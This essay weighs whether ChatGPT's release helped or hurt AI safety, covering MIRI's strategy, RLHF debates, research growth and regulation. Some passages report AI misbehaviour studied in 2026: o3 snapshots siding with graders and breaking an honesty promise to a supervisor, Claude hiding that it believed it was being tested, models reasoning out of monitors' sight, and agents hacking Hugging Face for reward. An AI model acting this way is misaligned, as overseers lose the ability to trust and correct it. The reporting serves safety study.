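Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI long before ChatGPT. He regards the company's founding in 2015 as close to the worst possible response to the danger from AI, because the founders planned to share the technology openly. By that standard he considered the commercial OpenAI of 2023 an improvement, though not enough of one. Asked what the company should do, he said he would rename it ClosedAI, get out of the Microsoft deal if possible and stop seeking attention. If it needed money, it could sell to businesses in a way that created little hype and didn't visibly push the field forward. He expected this version of OpenAI to fail too, but with more dignity.

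That is close to the alternative in which OpenAI never offers the public a chatbot. Delaying the launch until March would have changed almost nothing he objects to, and his anger about 2015 concerns the largest alternative, in which nobody makes OpenAI's bet on scaling. His objections are therefore weak evidence against launching on 30 November in particular, but much better evidence against the strategy behind the launch.

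MIRI's staff have also praised OpenAI. Rob Bensinger published a note on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares that strongly supported the company's decision to publish its alignment plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan itself, which was to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that just hearing about it ought to make any sensible person panic. Soares welcomed Altman's statement that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, and the company's promise to assist other developers rather than race them in the late stages of AGI development, but he doubted that OpenAI would do what it said.

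### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI has changed course before. Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large new research push. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", so MIRI was already looking for a new plan two years before ChatGPT.

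MIRI settled on a new strategy in 2023. In a January 2024 update, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. Stewart (2024) explained in the *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI changed its strategy because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop.

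ChatGPT contributed to both. The strategy update's opening summary lists ChatGPT's release among the developments that seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Policymakers were now discussing extinction, and doing so better than before. MIRI called this "a glimmer of hope".

In the fuller explanation further down, MIRI credits a wider range of events. It mentions GPT-3.5 only as bad news, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made it seem more likely that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. As good news, it cites the public's reasonable reactions to Yudkowsky's interview and article, warnings from the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and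 Anthropic. Four months later, in the May newsletter, MIRI tied the change more firmly to ChatGPT, writing that the chatbot's success had "sparked much of the post-2022 conversation about AI risk".

MIRI therefore credits ChatGPT with starting the conversation, and credits other people, itself included, with much of what turned the conversation to extinction.

The change in MIRI's audience was large. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, recalled that only the previous June a very knowledgeable fourth-year doctoral student had asked what alignment was. By the end of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, was opening a forum on AI by asking the guests, who included MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a doomsday scenario. MIRI wrote that at the start of that year it would not have predicted such interest.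 Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and Stewart added that it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

Yudkowsky had expected little from politics. In the February interview, he said that any remaining hope probably lay in a technical solution, and that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the technical problem. A month later, in TIME, he described "a tiny flash of hope" after friends told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the risk of extinction, tended to say that maybe we should not build AGI. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Two days after publication, he added a note saying he did not expect governments to adopt the ban.

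Using ChatGPT may have made people more receptive to warnings about AI than twenty years of essays had. When a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, posted extracts from the article as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but reasoned that if experts took the possibility seriously, it made sense to slow down drastically. Another thought the article overwrought but still wanted safeguards. A commenter in the same discussion argued that sensible people who had tried ChatGPT and knew little else about AI could tell intuitively that a powerful technology nobody understands, advancing fast and with little regulation, was dangerous. Four friends are too few to establish that ChatGPT had this effect, but the explanation is at least plausible.

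Even without ChatGPT, however, GPT-4 might have brought MIRI a similar audience by the summer. Yudkowsky's article appeared two weeks after GPT-4's release and includes an email from his partner about the surge of emotion she felt on the day it did so well on standardized tests.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented from the new strategy in a footnote to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and expected more from persuading scientists and decision-makers inside the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. One reader, commenting on the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that MIRI would probably fail to influence politics but succeed in discouraging people from technical work. MIRI itself said that its policy efforts were very unlikely to save us,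 but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

MIRI pressed on anyway, and more bluntly. In its later communications strategy, it stated that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, found the strategy strikingly direct.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

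OpenAI replies that AI improves continuously. Critics of MIRI often add that its argument depends on a sharp break between weak and strong AI, and that no such break has appeared in the past few years.

The argument depends on a threshold, but not on a sudden jump in abilities. A model could improve smoothly until it was able to win a conflict with humanity. People can recover from mistakes made before that point but not after it. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a laboratory might cross such a threshold without noticing, which is easier to imagine if progress is smooth.

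Smooth progress does help the optimists in one respect. The last model that could not overpower people would closely resemble the first one that could, so most of what researchers had learned about the earlier model should be true of the later one, except how it behaves when it has an opportunity that no earlier model had. That exception may not matter much if models behave well because of what they are trying to do, but it matters more than anything else if they behave well because misbehaving wouldn't work. Nobody can tell which is true just by watching a well-behaved chatbot, however many users it has. Researchers might be able to tell by examining the model's internals, which is one reason Soares wanted years of that work.

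Yudkowsky also expects fast change. His example is the board game Go. Computers became competitive with professional players, and within about a year one was beating champions. A year or so after that, DeepMind built a system that taught itself the game from scratch in three days. He thinks AI in general could advance even faster once it can build its own successors.

Altman wrote in his 2023 essay that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. Soares agreed, but he and Altman differed over whether the lessons learned while progress was slow would be enough to get through those final stages.

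Events since then have not settled the disagreement. Yudkowsky admitted in early 2023 that he had not seen ChatGPT coming, and a theory that didn't predict useful, popular and fairly harmless chatbots deserves a little less trust about what comes after them. Both sides can cite the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026. Believers in gradual progress can call it the kind of early warning that iterative deployment should produce, while pessimists can answer that after nearly four years of releases and lessons, AI agents were still attacking targets nobody had given them.

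Some critics object to Yudkowsky's near-certainty instead. In the same forum discussion, one commenter who put the chance of doom below 20% called his plan for airstrikes "absolutely insane". But someone can reject the airstrikes and still count the release as a loss. Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky has called his main technical opponent, is far less sure of disaster, yet Fortune (2023) reported that he too was seriously worried about a full-blown AI takeover. Even a 10% chance of losing everything is a good reason not to hurry. Defenders of the release therefore have to show that the lessons were worth the lost time, because arguing for a lower probability of disaster is not enough to answer this argument.

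### What would the extra years have bought?

It is awkward for MIRI to complain about lost research time, because its own main research programme had stalled before ChatGPT was released. The field as a whole had not produced a reliable method for making superhuman AI safe. If theorists were stuck because they had no real systems to study, a few more years without such systems might have achieved very little.

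Yudkowsky has said that most of MIRI's lines of research failed, that this is respectable because nobody knew beforehand that they would, and that the failures show how hard the problem is. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't show that more time would have helped them. Soares gives a better reason to think it would have. The work he wanted on the insides of models required models to examine, but in early 2023 it did not require newer ones.

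A footnote to the strategy update complicates their case. It says that he and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. They would rather people first found ways to enhance human minds and left alignment to the smarter people who resulted, which would presumably take decades. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have been eleven without ChatGPT. If the work needs thirty years, neither is nearly enough, and the release barely changed the odds of finishing in time. It would still have taken two years from everyone alive, which is a terrible loss, but a different one from losing the chance to solve the problem.

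MIRI thinks an international halt is the least hopeless plan left, so the release's political effects matter more than its effects on research. MIRI also thinks ChatGPT helped make a halt possible to discuss. Someone who accepted both claims could conclude that the release was good on balance. MIRI did not draw that conclusion in its strategy update or its newsletter, where it reported good and bad news without saying which outweighed the other. A pessimist might resist the conclusion because the boom that made governments more willing to consider shutting down frontier AI also made the industry far bigger and richer.

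By the same reasoning, the company slowdowns of late 2026 would probably satisfy a pessimist of this kind only in part. In 2023 Yudkowsky declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little, though he considered six months better than nothing. He would presumably say the same of Anthropic's six-week slowdown. OpenAI's request for an international body that could slow AI development is closer to the off switch that MIRI wanted in January 2024, provided that the body could also stop an unwilling company.

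## What did empirical alignment researchers gain from ChatGPT?

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defense of research on RLHF, the method that had helped to make ChatGPT pleasant to use. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and some people in AI safety had come to think that this research did more harm than good. His essay explains what empirical alignment researchers hope to learn from real systems, but he was much less supportive of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT than of the research.

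### Building the simple version first

Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on people's judgements, which are expensive to collect. He expected the method to work at first but to have problems later, when raters could no longer judge a system's actions or trust its good behaviour. He wanted researchers to work on those problems, but few would do so while they believed the basic method was hopeless, so he helped build it. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to go straight to human raters. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019.

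Christiano argued that it is hard to interest anyone in a speculative flaw in RLHF when nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. A working system also lets researchers check their predictions about risk, and he thought people in AI safety were taking some weak arguments too seriously. More ambitious proposals need the same methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so developers still have to train a model on a limited supply of human verdicts. He added that engineering experience would improve people's judgement about what is feasible. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano said some of those plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

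Critics said that RLHF makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which brings dangerous systems sooner. Paul Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that by the time RLHF mattered commercially, somebody else would have developed it. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying for a more painful tax code so that voters will oppose new taxes.

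Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the free chat page mattered more than RLHF, because it showed people how good language models had already become. He accepted the $10 billion estimate once Habryka explained that he meant a few per cent of all AI investment, but thought skipping the release would have delayed powerful AI by only a few weeks.

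Researchers soon had a test case in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Another participant in the discussion blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

Habryka probably makes the better argument in this exchange. A large company mostly needs to know that its chatbot won't do anything appalling, and RLHF may help more with that than with improving answers that are already good. But OpenAI had sold models tuned with human ratings since January 2022 without causing nearly as much excitement, so RLHF can't have been the only reason for ChatGPT's success. The claim that others would have developed RLHF looks stronger, because DeepMind had already built Sparrow with human feedback. But that evidence isn't entirely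 independent, because Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models, had moved to DeepMind by then.

The critics' other main objection was that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately train a model with weak raters and have better raters check the results. He also expected companies without RLHF to cover up the same symptoms by cruder means.

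This is a good answer for people who can train their own models, but everyone else sees only the finished product. The objection has become more serious since he answered it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) warns that training against bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and just try harder to avoid being penalised. He says the evidence of the last few years has only made this look more likely. That risk is a reason not to rely on RLHF, but researchers had to build it to get the evidence.

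In 2023 he conceded that a reasonable person could consider ChatGPT's release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". He also conceded that he had misjudged when the next stage of research would begin. He had expected methods like debate to start working on models smaller than the full GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He found this the most convincing argument against his own impact, because researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and worked on methods that suit smaller models in the meantime.

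### Was it the models or the release?

If the interesting experiments needed larger models, researchers gained a great deal from those models but much less from ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had done its early RLHF research years before, and outsiders could already pay to experiment on its models through the API. One commenter on Christiano's essay found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, the API model that came out the same week, "though much more annoying". OpenAI didn't release the weights of either model, so interpretability researchers got nothing new to examine.

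The release attracted investment that helped pay for the much stronger models that came after GPT-4. Defenders could count those models as a benefit to alignment researchers, but they would also have to count the time researchers lost because the models arrived sooner, which is the acceleration that critics object to.

The release directly gave OpenAI an enormous number of users to learn from, and other companies later learned from their own. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies, at scale, how people use Claude. The team has interviewed nearly 81,000 users and made a data set available to outside researchers. This work is useful for learning how chatbots affect people's work, reasoning and relationships, but less useful for finding out whether a model would deceive its developers if it could get away with it, which is what most alignment researchers want to know. The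 company that owns the product also decides how much of this data anyone else can see.

### Counting people and papers

The usual way to count safety researchers is to list AI safety organisations, estimate each one's staff from its website and add up the estimates. In 2022 this gave about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. In 2025 it gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, so the whole field had nearly tripled in three years.

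However, technical research was already growing quickly. A trend fitted in 2022 predicts 484 technical researchers in 2025, whereas the later count found 620 at active organisations. The difference of 136 is a crude estimate of how many people the boom added, and it may be too high because the later count also gives larger numbers for the years before ChatGPT. Non-technical work grew faster and sped up noticeably around 2023, which fits the idea that public attention helped.

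These counts leave out many academics who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. They can also be wrong about the organisations they include. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, but the count lists 10. The estimate of 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI also looks low. So the growth rate is more trustworthy than the totals, if the errors stayed about the same from year to year.

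The field no longer lacks recruits. Research fellowships, the usual way in, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. But organisations were struggling to find senior researchers to supervise the newcomers. A famous chatbot can attract applicants within months, but researchers need longer than that to gain the experience to supervise others.

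The most impressive growth is in papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, and uses a language model to decide which accepted papers concern safety. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold, especially between 2023 and 2024. This timing is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, since a researcher who switched to safety in early 2023 would have been publishing by 2024, but it is equally consistent with an effect of GPT-4.

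A broader count by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which includes topics such as data poisoning and algorithmic fairness, is less dramatic. ETO uses a model to pick out safety articles from research with English titles and abstracts, and warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong ones. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, had found growth of 315% from 2017 to 2022 and the same 2% share. Safety research therefore grew about as much in the five years ending a month after ChatGPT's release as in the five years ending a year later.

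Publication takes time, so figures that stop in 2023 could miss much of the effect. ETO's *AI safety* extends the data to 2024 and reports growth since 2019 of 66% in the United States and 365% in China. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted papers on responsible AI, another broad category, at leading conferences and found 992 in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024. The increase was about 29%, but it continued a steady rise that began in 2019.

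These counts can all be right. Safety was a tiny subject at the top conferences in 2019, so its share could grow enormously there while barely changing in AI research as a whole. Soares had argued that safety research would need to grow much faster than capabilities research to make up for the boom. By the broad measure, safety research had only kept pace with AI research by 2023. Its share grew far more at the top conferences, but paper counts don't measure how much of a company's computing power goes to safety and how much to capabilities.

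Safety funding is harder to measure than the number of papers, because AI companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety research. Outside the companies, only a few dozen people worldwide work on awarding AI safety grants, and they can't keep up with the field's needs. The boom may well have increased safety funding several times over, but nobody can show this from public accounts.

### What happened to OpenAI's promise

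OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team under Leike and Sutskever to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. ChatGPT's success probably contributed to this, since without it OpenAI would have had less computing power to share and less reason to reassure the public.

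Leike resigned ten months later. He complained that safety had come second to products, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and effects on society. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and laid foundations for deploying it safely, and that its safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They did not address the complaint about computing power.

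OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic to lead similar work. The field kept him, since the industry had grown enough for a researcher of his standing to find another well-funded employer. But the episode shows how insecure this kind of gain is. A team inside a company has to compete for computing power with the people building the next product, whereas a foundation grant usually comes with a contract.

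### What the research now yields

The research of 2026 is much closer to what Christiano hoped for than the counts are. A long-standing theoretical worry is that a model might learn to aim for high scores from the automated process that grades its answers in training, instead of doing what its developers want. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so watching them is not enough to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to do so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation founded in 2023.

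The researchers first had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, so that it would treat the claims as facts, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each followed the grader's preference. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, not how AI systems behave, because the model could have imitated any behaviour they described.

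Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and sided with the users.

Many of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Suppose the grader prefers double quotes in one copy's documents and single quotes in the other's, with the developers always preferring the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

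Δ = logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₂)

where *p*₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotes, *p*₂ is how often the second does, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using odds keeps the measure sensitive even when a model already does something almost always or almost never. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

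They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A snapshot from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing the grader's supposed preference therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by nearly 70 later.

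This is strong evidence that such training can make a model give more weight to its grader, but the tests were nearly all about coding, and the upward trend was stronger in some than in others. The snapshots also differed from the o3 that OpenAI sold, which had safety training. It is an open question whether that training removes the tendency or merely teaches the model what graders reward. Critics of RLHF were asking the same question in 2023.

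An outsider with an API account could not have done this study, because it required snapshots that only OpenAI had. It also required a model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which companies could afford partly because of the boom. The boom therefore helped researchers detect reward-seeking, but also funded more of the training that seems to cause it.

Researchers can also look for such tendencies inside the model. Its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates these into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together so that the descriptions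 capture more and more of the information in the activations. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

This training rewards a description only for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

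Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, had long hoped to understand them completely. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was concentrating on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but tools that translate activations into text are working well enough that Anthropic uses them to monitor models in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

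Lindsey also explains that the matter is urgent because companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So researchers are getting better tools, but written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models.

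### Disagreement among the researchers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving particular problems and measuring the results. One commenter on the paper complained that a generation of safety researchers had learned to think only in small improvements, so that "whole swathes of the field" were not even trying anything that could solve misalignment. The commenter was mostly criticising other parts of the field, and thought the DeepMind team's work considerably more relevant.

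If this is right, the growth in papers is much less encouraging, since a hundred papers that each improve a chatbot's behaviour slightly may make no progress on the main problem. But researchers who work on small problems with measurable answers at least find out when they are wrong, which researchers in the more ambitious programmes often did not.

Christiano now stands somewhere between these views. He writes that today's AI systems are not aligned with what people intend. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He thinks there is a lot of room to improve those methods, and that most alignment research should aim at a scientific understanding of current systems. One commenter on his post saw little sign of progress because, as far as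 they could tell, recent models from different companies had caused cybersecurity incidents at roughly similar rates despite very different investments in alignment.

He has also become less hopeful about one benefit of studying real systems. In 2023 he argued that researchers would learn from building RLHF and seeing where it failed. In 2026 he writes that seeing how methods fail might inspire better ones, but at this point he "wouldn't bet on it". He thinks the only interesting difference between a model that hacks into Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the American government may be that the second is smarter.

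He has therefore returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation trying to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict it without running the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks it studies, so this research hardly needed ChatGPT. However, its researchers now extensively use AI assistants that the boom helped fund.

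## Did the public alarm that followed ChatGPT produce better rules for AI?

Alignment researchers were experimenting on language models well before ChatGPT came out. Legislators could have done so too, but very few had a developer account. ChatGPT let them and their voters try a language model for themselves, so people who want laws on AI have more reason than most to be glad it was released. Some are glad, but others think the AI boom that followed has made good laws harder to pass.

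### Critch's verdict

Andrew Critch may have given the most favourable verdict on OpenAI of anyone badly worried about extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction had been his main professional aim for about 12 years, during which he worked at MIRI and became the first full-time employee of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023; the "x" stands for "existential"), he judged that OpenAI had reduced the risk on balance, mainly because its products were helpful enough, and fallible enough, to make public debate about AI less abstract.

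The public alarm depended on both ChatGPT's usefulness, which convinced people that powerful AI was on its way, and its mistakes, which gave them something to worry about. Anyone who had seen it write a decent letter and then invent a source had some idea of what alignment researchers were talking about.

Critch estimated humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. He had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and encouraged others to support it.

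Critch's verdict depends partly on how he expects disaster to happen. He put the chance of extinction by a single AI that escapes control, which is roughly what Yudkowsky fears, at 15–25%. He gave about 50% to a slower process, in which many AI systems that obey their owners compete until nobody controls the economy, and humanity dies out from pollution, exhausted resources and war. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because each system would already be doing what its owner wanted. Preventing it would take rules that bind everyone, so Critch places great value on an informed public. Someone who thinks alignment is most of the problem could accept everything he says about public debate and still think the release did more harm than good.

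Critch urged people to stop vilifying OpenAI, but he wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from training large models at all because he thought it had deployed them recklessly. In the discussion under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, one reader objected that Microsoft could deploy the models only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Another asked whether Critch's reasoning meant that Microsoft deserved even more praise than OpenAI, since its Bing chatbot behaved worse than ChatGPT and so made the danger more obvious. Mowshowitz credits this second point to Wei Dai in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* and agrees with it.

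Somebody replied that people find it more worrying when a company tries hard to make its product safe and fails than when it barely tries. That is plausible, but they admitted they hadn't asked any ordinary users. Dai's question also shows that Critch was conflating whether something had a good result with whether the people who caused it deserve thanks.

### Would the alarm have come anyway?

A reader of Critch's post passed on the more serious objection, which came from a private chat. Good things that followed the release might have happened anyway, so the release shouldn't automatically get credit for them. Suppose OpenAI had released nothing and the whole field had moved more slowly as a result. Some other product would eventually have scared the public, perhaps just as long before dangerous AI arrived. In that case, the release gained politicians no time, and the race it set off was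 still a real loss.

Governments have the time between the public waking up and AI becoming dangerous. If the release brought the first date forward by *a* months and the second by *d* months, governments gained *a* − *d* months. With an alarm 18 months earlier and dangerous AI six months earlier, they gained a year. If both came a year earlier, they gained nothing, and everyone who was already working on the problem lost a year. (These figures are only illustrations.)

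The forum post *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* similarly describes OpenAI's strategy as deploying early to lengthen the time between the world taking AI seriously and people losing control of it. The writer found this strategy "less crazy" than before, and thought rivals would have started catching up whenever anyone released an equivalent AI.

The reader who passed on the objection thought it framed the question correctly and that OpenAI had probably brought dangerous AI closer. But the reader answered that Google was perhaps six months from releasing something similar, and that if the releases had come further apart, people might have got used to each one without noticing how far AI had come. The reader called this "frogboiling", after the frog that supposedly stays in water heated slowly enough. ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all appeared within four months, which was hard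 to ignore.

If this is right, the haste that critics complain about was part of what made the release useful. It would also undermine OpenAI's argument that gradual releases let society adjust, since a society that adjusts comfortably may never write any rules.

Another commenter refused to give OpenAI any credit for sounding the alarm, arguing that this would reward the messenger for trouble it had helped to cause. In this commenter's view, somebody was going to release something like ChatGPT at some point, and most companies with such a product would have done so out of self-interest. This is a fair reason not to praise OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show whether governments gained time.

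### What the polls show

The Pew Research Center asked Americans before and after ChatGPT's release whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. That share was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release, and 52% in August 2023.

A rise of 14 points in eight months is large for a question like this, and a long-term trend is unlikely to explain it because the figure had been flat before. However, the same eight months included GPT-4, Bing's misbehaviour, the letter Critch signed and extensive press coverage, so we can't attribute the whole rise to ChatGPT. The question also asks about AI in daily life, so someone worried about losing a job or being cheated by a fake voice would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

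Pew's later figures are more relevant to the dispute over credit. Concern was at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so the public grew no more alarmed even though models had become far more capable since 2023. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 without causing much public worry. Both facts fit the idea that people notice sudden changes and get used to gradual ones, but they don't prove it. The people most inclined to worry may have started in 2023, leaving few others to persuade.

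### From alarm to rules

The first political results were two public statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the letter that Critch had signed, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew heavy media coverage and over 30,000 signatures, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), but also strong criticism from many people who work on AI policy. In May the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, contrasted the March letter's call for a moratorium with the May statement, which was short enough for him to print in full.

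The second statement was much easier for a company head to sign because it committed nobody to anything. Some critics thought it put the wrong risk first; *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. No leading laboratory paused because of the letter, so it failed to achieve its aim, but both statements made it more respectable to talk about extinction. There is good evidence that the wave of releases prompted them, though the letter named GPT-4 and not ChatGPT. If OpenAI had shown the public nothing until March, a similar letter would probably have appeared that summer.

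Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, signed both. He said in April 2023 that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but progress had sped up unexpectedly. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades.

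Bengio's change of mind is useful evidence for Critch's view. He knew the research as well as anyone and had heard the arguments about risk from colleagues, yet he changed his view only when the systems surprised him. Senators presumably needed that kind of surprise even more. But Bengio described a change in his estimate of how fast AI was advancing, so a laboratory demonstration of GPT-4 might have had much the same effect on him.

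Britain moved fastest. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, citing ChatGPT as an example. In November it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired.

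This is the best-supported link between ChatGPT's release and government action. The dates fit, the British government named the product, and no such plan existed beforehand. It is less clear how much the institutes have achieved. They can test models when companies cooperate, but they cannot stop a release. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

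The summit also depended on Rishi Sunak, who was Britain's prime minister until July 2024. Delaying ChatGPT by a few months would not have changed much, but if the public had become alarmed two years later, someone else would have had to want the summit.

In the European Union, ChatGPT changed a law that was already being negotiated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can put to almost any use. Member states had begun to discuss such models before ChatGPT. On 6 December 2022 they agreed on a position that covered them, but ChatGPT had come out only the week before, too recently to have inspired it.

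The detailed obligations came later. The European Parliament added duties for developers of these models in June 2023, and the final Act has a stricter category for models that might pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. So there is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's release strengthened the rules, but Europe would probably have had some rules for general-purpose models without it.

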